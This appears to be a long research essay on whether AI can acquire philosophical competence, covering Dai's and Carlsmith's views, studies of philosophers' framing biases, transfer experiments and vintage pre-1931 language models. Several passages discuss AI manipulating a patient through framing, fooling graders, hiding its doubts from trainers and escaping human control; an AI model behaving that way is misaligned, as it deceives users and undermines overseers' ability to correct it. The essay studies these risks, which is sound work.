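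The reply works as long as nobody treats the list of priorities as a checklist. Dai explains the danger in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see it, and illegible if they can't. He expects leaders to hold back an AI system while legible problems remain open. If researchers solve only those problems, leaders will release the system sooner, leaving less time for work on the illegible ones. On this argument, making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

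One reader doubted that leaders would hold anything back. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The reader also suspected that people neglect many of these problems for good reason, and thought most of the problems on Dai's 2019 list could wait until after people build advanced AI, as long as the AI lets people correct it.

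If that is right, the third premise is false for most questions, because people could undo the AI's mistakes. Dai referred the reader to his argument that human morality is often the product of competition for status, and that people may not be fit to correct those mistakes. The reader then suggested finding better people by devising a test of philosophical competence, searching the whole world for talent, and letting the winners think in isolation from public pressure. So the plan to put off the listed problems came to depend on a way to recognize philosophical competence, which the capacity-first approach also needs.

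Dai concluded that convincing leaders that they probably can't see some important problems might do more good than showing them those problems one by one. He thought it very risky for them to base major decisions about AI on only the problems they could see. A list of problems is much less likely to mislead anyone if it comes with this warning.

### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith also expects AI systems to meet unfamiliar questions, but he doesn't think anyone has to solve them first. He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In his account, people know how to apply a concept such as honesty to familiar cases, and part of philosophers' work is to extend it to unfamiliar ones. They compare general principles with their intuitions about cases and revise both until they fit together, a result called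 reflective equilibrium. An AI that could do this well would not need a list of the cases in advance.

Carlsmith writes about "human-like" rather than "correct" philosophy because some questions, such as whether people may use pigs in medical experiments, may have no objectively correct answer. Different ways of extending present moral practice could give different answers, and people may still care that an AI extends it the way they would. If so, teaching an AI philosophy is more like raising it in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

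He then separates two things that developers need:

- *Capability.* The AI can do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse after reflection. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to be able to do this by default, though perhaps later than people would like.
- *Disposition.* The AI actually does philosophy in that way. Carlsmith considers this the harder part. A skilled con artist may understand honesty better than most people do, and still not be honest.

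Carlsmith accepts the first two premises and limits the third. He points out that people make philosophical mistakes all the time, usually without disaster. An AI does not need subtle philosophy to know that people don't want it to kill them or escape from their control, and in many other cases it can ask. Borderline cases also tend to matter less. Someone who values life may not know whether a self-copying pattern in a computer is alive, but the features that make this doubtful also make it matter less. Even an AI with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty could behave honestly enough in the cases that matter.

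He therefore denies that people must now solve the great questions about consciousness, decision theory or the nature of morality, or even "meta-solve" them, that is, be confident about what a solution would look like or what procedure would lead to one. He thinks people have to take the next few steps well, but don't need to know where those steps will eventually lead. This conflicts with Dai's hope for metaphilosophy as much as with any plan to finish a list of problems.

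### Why manipulation can't wait

Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation. He thinks systematic manipulation of people by AI systems would be a permanent catastrophe, and nobody has a good account of where manipulation begins. Brainwashing clearly counts, but emotional rhetoric is harder to classify. Parents and advertisers have some influence over people, but an advanced AI might be able to predict exactly how a person will respond to each thing it could say.

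Suppose a patient asks such an AI whether to have an operation. The AI predicts that the patient will agree if it says that 90 percent of patients survive, and refuse if it says that 10 percent die. Both statements are true. It could give both figures, but it predicts that the patient will then follow whichever comes first. Asking the patient which order to use doesn't help if the answer depends on how the AI asks, because the AI can still predict which decision it will bring about.

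Carlsmith describes this as one of three obstacles to asking people what counts as manipulation. The other two are that the situation may be too complicated for anyone to understand and that there may be no time. He would leave questions such as how to govern the settlement of space until AI can help with them. But people can't leave the question of manipulation until then, because the AI systems helping them could already be manipulating them.

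To prepare AI for such cases, Carlsmith suggests training it on examples of good philosophical reasoning. He especially wants examples of people applying a principle to a new situation in practice, rather than the theoretical arguments in most academic papers. Expert philosophers would grade the AI's reasoning, with help from other AI systems once it became too advanced for people to grade alone. Researchers would also let models reflect on their own principles under safe conditions and study what they conclude. Much of the training would therefore consist of particular cases, although his goal is a general disposition.

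### Dai's objections to Carlsmith

Dai was among the first to reply to Carlsmith, on 30 January 2026. He wrote that human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive, and that there is no final standard to check it against. An AI that optimizes for human approval may find arguments that fool its graders, and he thought using AI to help with grading had produced underwhelming results so far. He also warned that an AI could look competent at philosophy while lacking important parts of it. If people discovered this when the AI was already better than them at most other things, it might be too late to stop.

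This last objection brings back the third premise. People can correct most philosophical mistakes, as Carlsmith argues, but only while they can still recognize a mistake and act on it. An AI could keep them from recognizing mistakes by manipulating them, or from acting on them by outgrowing their control. Carlsmith concedes much of this when discussing manipulation.

Dai also asked whose philosophy the AI should learn. Even within one tradition, philosophers disagree so much that many must be wrong. Dai found it unacceptable for developers either to impose their own tradition on everyone else or to have AI reproduce the whole range of human philosophies. Carlsmith treats this as a version of the familiar question of whose values an AI should follow, and deliberately leaves it open. That is reasonable in an essay about methods, but anyone who collects training examples will have to answer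 it.

Another reader warned against making reflective equilibrium part of the definition of human-like philosophy. Philosophers such as Peter Singer have long criticized the method for relying on intuitions that may be mistaken. An AI trained to use it would have learned one side of an unsettled dispute in metaphilosophy.

### Designs that work whoever is right

A third reply is that developers could design AI so that the outcome does not depend on the answers. Dai's 2019 list already included a proposal to encourage designs that would probably turn out well whichever theory of the nature of morality is true. In a later version of the proposal, researchers would explain why the design gives a good or acceptable result under each position that people now find plausible. For example, an AI that searches for moral truths and acts on them might do badly if there are none, while an AI that acts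 on whatever its users would want after reflection might do badly if there are moral truths that its users would never discover. A neutral design would have to avoid both failures.

This reply denies the second premise, since a neutral design could cover questions that nobody has solved. But researchers can check a design only against positions they have listed. If they had checked a design in 2010 against every published approach to Sleeping Beauty, they would have missed the approach Armstrong published in 2011. They would also need to check combinations of positions, because a design that is safe under each position separately may fail under some combination. With three positions on each of ten questions, there are 30 positions but 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

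Someone also has to decide which positions are plausible. The Oxford philosophers discuss building AI systems in which several proposed signs of consciousness, or of its absence, occur together, so that rival theories would agree about whether the systems are conscious. But no design can satisfy every existing view, because, as they also note, these range from the claim that every electron is conscious to the claim that no human is.

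Refusing to take sides is not always neutral. Anthropic's statement that it is unsure about Claude's moral status favours neither answer, but Suleyman objects that training a model on the statement changes the model's behaviour in a way that is dangerous even if the uncertainty is sincere.

Designs that assume less may be safer than designs checked against more philosophical positions. An AI that put off irreversible decisions, for example, would allow more time for questions that nobody has thought of yet. On some views, though, even delay does harm, because if present systems can suffer, every month of waiting prolongs the suffering. If neutral designs and metaphilosophy both prove too hard, the later proposal's fallback is for researchers to tell company leaders, governments and the public about the difficulty, and not let them accept a plan with hidden philosophical assumptions.

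### Does the argument favour the capacity-first approach?

The argument shows that a finished set of answers would not be enough, but few supporters of the problem-first approach think it would be. They expect work on particular problems to produce general lessons, and a method can apply to cases its inventors never considered. Zagzebski's recipe for counterexamples, for example, works against definitions of knowledge that nobody has proposed yet. The second premise is therefore weaker for methods than for answers. It still has some force, because most of the methods philosophers found this way have helped only with closely related problems.

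Dai's point about whole classes of problems also applies to the capacity-first approach. Developers who announce that an AI is good at philosophy in general must have tested it on some set of questions, and that set is a list too. The AI could do well on every question in it and still fail on a kind that none of the testers had thought of.

The capacity-first approach would have an advantage if philosophical competence corrects itself, as Dai guessed in 2019. An AI that kept examining its own methods might eventually discover the kind of question it had been getting wrong, whereas errors in a fixed set of answers would remain. But the argument from unlisted questions doesn't show that philosophical competence corrects itself, so that claim needs separate evidence.

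A general ability can also be worth having even if it is incomplete. Bentham's Bulldog describes a future in which upgraded versions of present models make competent philosophical decisions without solving every question, though much value would probably be lost. In an online discussion of Dai's work, one participant similarly thought it would be far easier for society to secure 80 or 90 percent of the future's value through philosophy and politics together than to secure all of it. Another participant answered that at least a few people should still work on metaphilosophy, because everyone else may be judging the whole plan by the wrong standards. The first agreed, as long as those people chose something much narrower than solving every problem at once.

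A narrower task is to make an AI notice when it isn't competent to answer a question. It could then stop and ask, or put off an irreversible decision, even if it had no idea how to solve the problem. After replying to Carlsmith, Dai added that people might still be able to pause AI development late in the process if the AI systems realized they were bad at philosophy and understood why that was dangerous. He expects AI to lack this self-knowledge by default, but thinks it may be somewhat easier to supply than philosophical competence.

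## Is philosophical competence one skill or many?

An AI that realized it was bad at philosophy could ask for help, but its developers would still have to work out how to improve it. Suppose they train it thoroughly on Newcomb's problem, Sleeping Beauty and a few other problems, and it then has to advise a patient whose decision about an operation depends on which of two true statements they hear first. The training should help if philosophical competence is one skill, but if it is many, the AI could solve every puzzle about predictors and copies and still advise the patient badly.

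How developers should test an AI also depends on the answer. If philosophical competence is a single skill, good work in decision theory is a reason to trust the AI's ethics. Otherwise, developers would have to test every subject separately, including those nobody has thought of. A single skill would also remove much of the disagreement between the problem-first and capacity-first approaches, because almost any hard problem would train the general ability. With many skills, there would be no general ability to train, and problem-first researchers would need at least one problem from every area.

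### A general method with three parts

Dai leans towards the view that philosophical competence is one skill. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* he suggests that philosophy may be a way of solving any problem, though a painfully slow one. A person can spend a lifetime on one question without becoming very confident in an answer. He gives little argument that philosophy is this general, saying only that we don't seem to have a reason to doubt it.

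He does give this general method some structure by dividing it into three activities: proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing how one does both. Gettier's paper illustrates all three. Gettier proposed a counterexample, and other philosophers evaluated it. Many of them then began checking whether each new definition of knowledge counted luckily true beliefs as knowledge, which changed what they proposed and accepted.

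Developers could train a model only to judge arguments as good philosophers do, then have a search program look for the arguments it rates highest. Dai thinks this might work, but he sees no grounds for confidence that developers can safely leave out the other two activities. An evaluator trained on the philosophy of 1962 would keep applying the standards of 1962, however long the search ran. Training a model to imitate philosophers' whole output has a similar problem, since the model could match every past argument and still reach different conclusions.

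So philosophical competence could consist of several skills even if each one applies across subjects. An AI might evaluate arguments well in ethics, logic and anthropics but never propose anything new in any of them.

### Philosophy as one more science

Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, thinks philosophy is much less unusual than most philosophers believe. He counts it as a science, though like mathematics it is not a natural one, and argues that it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. In his view, philosophers study knowledge itself rather than the word "knowledge", just as ornithologists study birds, and they make progress through small contributions from thousands of people, some great and some mediocre. He usually defends this view by arguing that an alleged difference between philosophy and the sciences rests on a misdescription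 of one or the other, or is minor.

The April 2026 post *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* argues that if philosophers and scientists use largely the same methods, an AI that can do science should be able to do philosophy. It adds that if progress comes in small steps, developers can run many copies of the AI on separate subproblems at once, without waiting for a genius. The post still concludes, tentatively, that Dai is more likely to be right.

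Dai finds it suspicious that the same methods would work equally well for science and philosophy, when people understand science so much better. Logic and set theory describe mathematical reasoning fairly well, and Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction does something similar for science, but philosophy has nothing comparable. One reader of the post said that physicists and mathematicians settle their basic terms and move on, while philosophers have to ask how people form categories while using those same categories to think. The reply was that scientists also depend on concepts that might mislead them, so the difference is one of degree. Another reader thought philosophy differs mainly in how easily people get stuck in wrong answers, because contradictions are harder to see than in mathematics and people get no feedback from reality.

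Even if Williamson is right, the optimistic conclusion about AI doesn't quite follow. Some sciences are much easier for a machine than others, since a program can check a proof in seconds but the results of a drug trial take months. Philosophy could be an ordinary science and still be among the last that AI masters. Williamson's view also doesn't imply that philosophical competence is a single skill. Being a good kidney specialist doesn't make someone a good particle physicist, and the branches of philosophy may differ just as much.

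Research on expertise gives some support to that last possibility. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to players for a few seconds. A master remembered positions from real games far better than a beginner did, but lost this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. The advantage came from knowledge of chess, not from an excellent memory in general. Similarly, a decision theorist who quickly sees what is wrong with a new decision rule may be relying on hundreds of remembered puzzles, which would be of little use on a question about animal pain.

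### What studying philosophy does for students

The largest study of whether philosophical training carries over to other kinds of thinking is *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (Prinzing and Vazquez, 2025). It used records of 649,511 undergraduates at 804 American colleges, including 4,843 philosophy majors. Philosophy majors get high scores on graduate entrance tests, but this could mean that able students choose philosophy, so Prinzing and Vazquez adjusted the scores for how well the students had done on tests before college.

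A student one standard deviation above average in verbal ability had 57 percent greater odds of majoring in philosophy. Even after the adjustment, philosophy majors averaged 573 out of 800 on the verbal part of the Graduate Record Examination, compared with 540 for other students. On the law school test, which is mostly about logic, they averaged 157, compared with 155. They ranked first among 57 majors on both. On the quantitative part of the graduate exam, they ranked 30th and did no better than other students.

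So training in philosophy may improve reasoning beyond philosophy, but not all reasoning. The evidence is not conclusive, because nobody assigned students to majors at random and the earlier test had no section on logic, so philosophy students may have had some of their advantage in logic before they studied philosophy. The tests also have answer keys, so they show that philosophy students get better at questions other people can mark, but not that work on one philosophical problem helps with another.

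There is a serious concern that people who study philosophy may already be more reflective than others before they start. *One Way To Do Philosophy* describes a sample of about 4,000 people in which those with philosophical training did up to three times better on tests of reflection. These tests use questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. (The answer is 5 minutes, not 100.) But Prinzing and Vazquez had found earlier that students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course already scored far above the general population.

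### Trolley problems in a different order

Philosophers have done less well when tested on their own subject. In one trolley problem, called Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, called Push, the only way to save the five is to push a man in front of the boxcar. People who read Push first tend to judge Switch more harshly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) that the order shifted professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's.

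The order of the cases also affected which principles philosophers endorsed. According to the doctrine of double effect, using someone's death as a means to save others is worse than causing it as a side effect, which would explain why Push seems worse than Switch. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had read Switch first, and 46 percent if they had read Push first. When the researchers also arranged a second pair of cases to shift opinion the same way, the figures were 70 and 28 percent. Among people with a doctorate in philosophy and a background in ethics, they were 62 and 29 percent. Schwitzgebel interprets these results to mean that some philosophers judged the cases much as anyone would and then chose a principle to fit their judgments.

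Three years later the two researchers tried to eliminate the effect. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They made half of each group wait 15 seconds before answering and told them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. Everyone rated the actions from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Among all participants who read Switch and Push, 24 percent rated them equally when Switch came first, and 45 percent did when Push came first.

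Philosophical training and reflection did not noticeably reduce these shifts, and neither did familiarity with the cases, claimed expertise on them, or a claim to have held stable opinions beforehand. The results were similar for choices about an expected disaster, such as a disease that threatens 800 people, where respondents choose between a programme that saves 200 for certain and one that has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble when the outcomes were described in terms of deaths, but only 32 percent did when the same outcomes were described in terms of lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83 and 43 percent.

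The new study did not replicate one of the earlier findings. The order of the cases made no clear difference to philosophers' endorsement of double effect, which was 59 percent when Switch came first and 62 percent otherwise. So the evidence for order effects is much stronger for judgments about cases than for endorsement of principles.

*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a later paper by Horvath and Wiegmann, tested how five kinds of irrelevant change affected the judgments of moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, a man can lure a shark away from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople were more inclined to agree that he should do it when the question mentioned the five he would save instead of the fisherman he would kill. Philosophers showed no significant difference there, though they did in a version of the disease problem. Overall, the effects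 were somewhat smaller for philosophers, but the gap was not statistically significant. If philosophers have an advantage, it seems to depend on the case, and nobody could have predicted which cases without testing them.

These studies are hard to reconcile with a single skill that improves everything a philosopher does. Knowing the published arguments about the trolley problem doesn't necessarily make someone's judgments about it steadier than a chemist's. But the studies measure only quick evaluation. Philosophers in the reflection group typically spent a minute or two on a scenario, whereas they may spend years on a paper and have colleagues point out its inconsistencies. The results still matter for AI because expert graders who train a model would probably make many quick judgments of this kind. Their feedback would then depend partly on the order in which they read the answers.

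### Skill and opinion in language models

A model's philosophical skill is hard to measure when experts disagree about the answers. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues addressed this difficulty for decision theory with a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. It measures competence with questions whose answers all decision theorists accept, such as what evidential decision theory recommends in a given case. It measures opinion separately, by asking what one should actually do, which decision theorists dispute.

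Models differed widely in their opinions, but each model was fairly consistent across types of question. The most competent models leaned more towards evidential decision theory. This may be because better reasoners see its merits, but it could also be because abler models had learned more from online writing that recommends taking only the closed box, or because their developers had trained them to be cooperative. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, more professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes than taking only one.

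Those models are now two years old, but separating skill from opinion is still useful. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division for law. Judges who read the same statutes can reach different verdicts because they disagree about what law is and where it comes from. One task in the benchmark tests whether a model understands such views, and another tests whether it can apply them in legal reasoning. A model that did well only on the first would be like a student who can summarize Kant but cannot say what a Kantian should do about a new case.

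General impressions are a poor substitute for such tests. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, concludes that they can replicate philosophical reasoning convincingly, particularly to non-specialists. In 2023, Schwitzgebel and two colleagues trained GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and mixed four of its answers with one of Dennett's own. Experts on Dennett picked out the real answer only about half the time, and ordinary readers did little better than chance. GPT-3 was a weak reasoner by present standards, so a model evidently needs much less skill to sound like a philosopher than to be one. Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models above most philosophy undergraduates and below doctoral students, but this is one person's estimate.

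### Scores that rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and proposed that a general factor influenced all their marks. Researchers have since looked for a general factor in AI. In 2023 David Ilić found that a single factor accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the scores of 1,232 language models. Ryan Burnell and colleagues compared 29 models on 27 tasks that year and needed three factors to explain the variation. They called these reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

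A shared factor in language models' scores doesn't show that training a model on one subject will help it with another, or that philosophy must improve along with everything else. Among children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary, arithmetic and shoe size all increase with age, but arithmetic lessons don't make children's feet grow. Similarly, newer language models are usually trained with more data and computing power, which improves most scores at once.

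It is also uncertain what the scores measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were abilities. A model that chooses correctly among four statements about Hume has shown that it knows something about Hume, but not that it would notice a new philosophical problem. The large collections of benchmarks consist mainly of questions with answer keys, like this one.

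### From mathematics to philosophy

AI's progress on checkable questions is clearest in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

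Two of these results resemble philosophy because Fable and Claude refuted a general claim by constructing a case in which it fails, as Gettier did. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up by brute force, so finding it took something other than blind search. An AI that can do this might well be able to construct counterexamples to a definition of manipulation.

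But a model that produces counterexamples also needs a way to tell whether they succeed. Anyone can check the algebraic counterexample by calculation, but checking Gettier's requires judging whether Smith's luckily true belief counts as knowledge, which calculation can't settle. A model trained against a proof checker gets reliable feedback on its errors. In philosophy, the feedback would be less reliable because it would come from people, who rate the trolley cases Switch and Push differently depending on which they read first.

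Bentham's Bulldog gives a reason for optimism from human history. Humans evolved a general ability to reason because it helped them survive, and the ability to work on philosophical questions like Newcomb's problem came as a by-product. Training that makes an AI superhuman in checkable subjects might likewise improve its philosophy. The analogy makes some carry-over plausible, but human philosophical ability is uneven, as the disease problem shows, and an AI's might be uneven in other places. Experience so far is also mixed. The researcher who reported in 2026 that models were good at combining known results in agent foundations found them almost useless for new theory.

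### Choosing ways of reasoning by their record

Carl Shulman proposes trying to produce carry-over deliberately, by picking the way of reasoning with the best record on checkable questions. He explained the idea on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024. Developers would first write rules of reasoning in ordinary language, much as Anthropic writes principles for its models. One rule might be to ask whether an argument would seem as good if the political parties in it were swapped. Another might be to state a hypothesis before looking at the data.

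Shulman's main evidence that rules can matter this much comes from science. By his account, only about half the studies in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat them. Some journals now agree to publish a study before anyone knows its result, so researchers gain nothing by adjusting their analysis afterwards. Those studies hold up about as often as they should.

He adds two safeguards. The set of rules should be small and simple, because a large enough set could just contain the answers. Developers should also train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, then improve the rules until the AI fails. They would next check the rules on hard cases, such as whether the AI could have foreseen quantum mechanics from what people knew in 1900, and only then apply them to questions without known answers.

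Shulman expects some moral questions to become checkable. Defenders of the divine right of kings made factual claims about what God had ordained. Opponents of letting women into the professions argued that women didn't want to join them, which left it unclear why anyone needed to keep them out. Consistent reasoning exposes such errors without any theory of ethics. This is a strong point in favour of the plan, and it probably applies to many current disputes.

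The plan is weaker where the disagreement doesn't come from factual errors. Suppose two systems each answer 900 of 1,000 checkable questions correctly. One treats strong feelings about particular cases as evidence in ethics, and the other gives them no weight. They agree about chemistry and elections, where such feelings rarely come up, but disagree about whether someone may push the man in front of the boxcar. Their records give no reason to prefer either system. Similarly, the rewards in CoinRun didn't distinguish "get the coin" from "go right" until somebody moved the coin. No comparable test can be run on the two systems, because nobody knows the right answer about the boxcar.

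Shulman himself notes that some kinds of test question are in short supply. Researchers can collect millions of independent facts about people's private lives, but there is only one history of physics. An AI that has learned from its mistakes about quantum mechanics also has a strong hint about nuclear weapons, so the two topics don't provide independent tests. The questions most like philosophical ones, which require a new way of seeing a subject, are therefore the scarcest.

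### Training that discourages doubt

Dai worries that alignment training, which is supposed to make AI do what people want, could damage the skill that all these plans try to build. Nobody has settled what values are or whether there are moral truths, so a philosophically competent AI should be uncertain about both. It also can't be certain that serving its users is right, because moral truths, if there are any, may sometimes conflict with what those users want. Training that rewards complete commitment to human wishes would penalize the reasoning that leads to this doubt.

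He describes several ways a model might adapt. It might become convinced that there are no moral truths, because that would make obedience easier to justify. It might profess uncertainty about ethics in general but never apply it to its own values. Or it might keep its doubts and learn to hide them. The same tension arises when people correct an AI that understands the question better than they do.

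One reply is that some systems could do philosophical research without acting on it, while others only follow instructions. Another is that people already manage a similar tension. A judge can doubt the foundations of law and still apply it faithfully, and an AI could likewise accept human oversight because it is unsure of its own reasoning. Dai's argument is strongest against training that demands certainty, and he says he is unsure how much weight the argument deserves.

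Such training would do less damage if philosophical competence is many skills, since a model that reasons badly about its own values might still reason well about Sleeping Beauty. If competence is one skill, a habit of stopping whenever an argument becomes inconvenient could spread to every subject, just as good habits could. In experiments, training models on one narrow subject has made them misbehave much more broadly, which is a reason to take that risk seriously.

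### An experiment on transfer

Comparing different models can't separate the hypotheses, because larger models do better at almost everything. Researchers could instead make five copies of one model and train each differently. One copy would practise decision theory, another anthropics and a third extending concepts to new cases. A fourth would get the same amount of training in mathematics, and a fifth would learn only to write in the style of good philosophy. Researchers would then test all five on the same newly invented problems.

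The pattern of improvement would be informative. For the copy that practised decision theory, the hypotheses predict something like this, with made-up gains in percentage points:

| If competence is | New decision problems | Anthropics | Extending concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| one skill | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| shared within families of problems | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| separate for each subject | 10 | 0 | 0 |

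If the copy trained in mathematics improved just as much, the benefit would come from general reasoning, and practice in philosophy would add little. If the copy trained in style did, the graders would be rewarding polished writing.

Dai's three activities need separate scores. To test evaluation, researchers could plant errors in new arguments and check whether the model finds them, and whether its verdict stays the same when they change the order or wording. Experts who don't know which copy they are grading could rate the objections it proposes. The third activity is harder to observe. Researchers could introduce an unfamiliar argument halfway through the test and check whether the model uses it on later problems where it is relevant, but not on others.

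They would also have to distinguish skill from opinion, as the 2024 dataset does. A copy trained on Newcomb's problem and the clones might simply learn to recommend cooperation everywhere. It would seem to have applied what it learned to new problems until it was tested on the smoking lesion, where there is nobody to cooperate with.

The middle row of the table is the best guess from the human and historical evidence. UDT helped with a whole family of puzzles but with very little outside it, and philosophy students improved in logic but not in mathematics. If the experiment confirmed this, developers could cover a great deal by training on one or two problems from each family, though they would still have to find out how many families there are.

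## Testing AI on advances left out of its training data

The experiment on transfer needs newly invented problems, which have no answer key. Philosophers have had decades to look for flaws in the answers to old problems, but today's language models were trained on both the problems and the answers. In a rediscovery test, researchers train a model only on text written before a known advance, give it the problem as it stood at the time, and see whether it makes the same advance.

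### Einstein's problem in 1911

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test of this kind at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to *Can AI Achieve "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthroughs?* (Zhang, 2026), he wants to train a language model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. He regards this as a test of general intelligence. *Hassabis Changes His Tune on AGI* (Cheng, 2026) describes a version with a 1901 cutoff, in which the model has to produce the work Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity.

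The cutoff determines how much of the discovery is left for the model to make. By the end of 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and had argued that someone in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. A model with a 1911 cutoff could start from both ideas if its training text included German physics journals, whereas one with a 1901 cutoff would have neither.

Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 does not work as well. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it relates only indirectly to the question. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite known discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms, but a model may still recognize the puzzle. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a result from a finished model and asking the model to derive it again. This would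 preserve the model's other abilities, but related knowledge is hard to remove, and a little further training can restore knowledge that seemed to be gone. To remove Gettier's paper, for example, researchers would also have to remove sixty years of replies and every textbook discussion of related cases, such as the fake barn example.

### Models that have read only old text

The AI researcher Owain Evans calls models trained only on text from before some past date "vintage" models. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, he considers dates from 200 AD to 2019. Several groups have since built such models. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents one for classical Chinese, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents several for pre-1918 Polish.

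The largest of these models in English are talkie, described in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), and TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026). Economic historians trained the Ranke-4B models. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained GPT-1900. *GPT-1905* has the same design but uses slightly later text. In the table, parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are words or parts of words.

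| Model | Cutoff | Parameters (billions) | Training text (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 22 |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.3 | about 40 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 54 |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 4 | 80 |
| talkie | end of 1930 | 13 | 260 |

All of these models are weak by present standards. Luo and colleagues gave several models multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. GPT-1900 got 37 percent right, TypewriterLM 43 percent and talkie 56 percent, while a modern model less than a third of talkie's size got 77 percent. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, talkie did poorly even at filling gaps in passages.

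One cause is that computers have to transcribe old pages from scans. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30 percent as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer AI transcribers make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts.

Later text also leaks into the training data. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, yet an earlier version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, and the current one can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits from their texts. In the examples that teach TypewriterLM to follow instructions, they also limited each answer to words from a passage written before 1913, plus a few common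 ones such as "the". TypewriterLM still gave an answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced the leak to a series of volumes that the library had dated by the year the series began.

Luo and colleagues also tested the models on 1,744 historical events. Both talkie and TypewriterLM showed knowledge of fewer than 1 percent of the events after their cutoffs. But the best version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and some correct details for only 6 percent of the events before its cutoff. A model with such poor recall of its own period could have been trained on a good deal of text about later events without the test revealing it.

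### What the models have rediscovered

Nobody has reported a model passing Hassabis's test. Hla made the most direct attempt, with a model called Machina Mirabilis. By Zhang's account, Hla gave the model descriptions of physical observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity. The model usually failed, mostly imitating the phrasing of old physics texts. But it once suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta.

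That near miss is hard to interpret, because the training text may include material from after December 1900, when Max Planck introduced quanta of energy. Zhang describes the text as coming from before 1900, but the notes on *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the model on which Hla's physics models build, list physics texts from up to 1905. According to the notes on *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 had also seen some text from after 1900. A model trained on text about Planck's quanta would have had much less left to discover.

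Levine and colleagues tried a task that is easier to check. They gave a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, to models trained on text from before 1931, then asked the models to write new ones. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, they gave the model a program that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

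Models trained on data instead of old books have had similar trouble. In July 2026 Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues gave a model the orbits of imaginary planets that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different incorrect law for each planetary system.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind offers an explanation in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He thinks a language model could plausibly work out what follows from Einstein's assumptions but could not arrive at the assumptions themselves. Einstein had too little data to infer them from, and he could not deduce them because they were his starting points. The mathematical results of 2026 make Zahavy's claim about what a model could not do look too strong. Zhang reports that Mullainathan considers the AI refutation of Erdős's conjecture a real conceptual advance, because the AI introduced some small new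 abstractions, although it was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature.

Nobody appears to have tested whether AI can rediscover a philosophical advance left out of its training data. The nearest precedent is *ProgressGym* (2024), which uses models trained on historical text to study moral progress. It leaves open how a model could arrive at a new moral concept rather than extend existing ones. Levine and colleagues suggest one target with a philosophical core, Turing's 1936 paper defining what a mechanical procedure is, but they report no attempt at it.

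### A model that stops in 1962

Gettier's paper, which appeared in June 1963, would be a good first target because it is short and readers need little special knowledge to follow it. The model should be trained only on text from 1962 or earlier.

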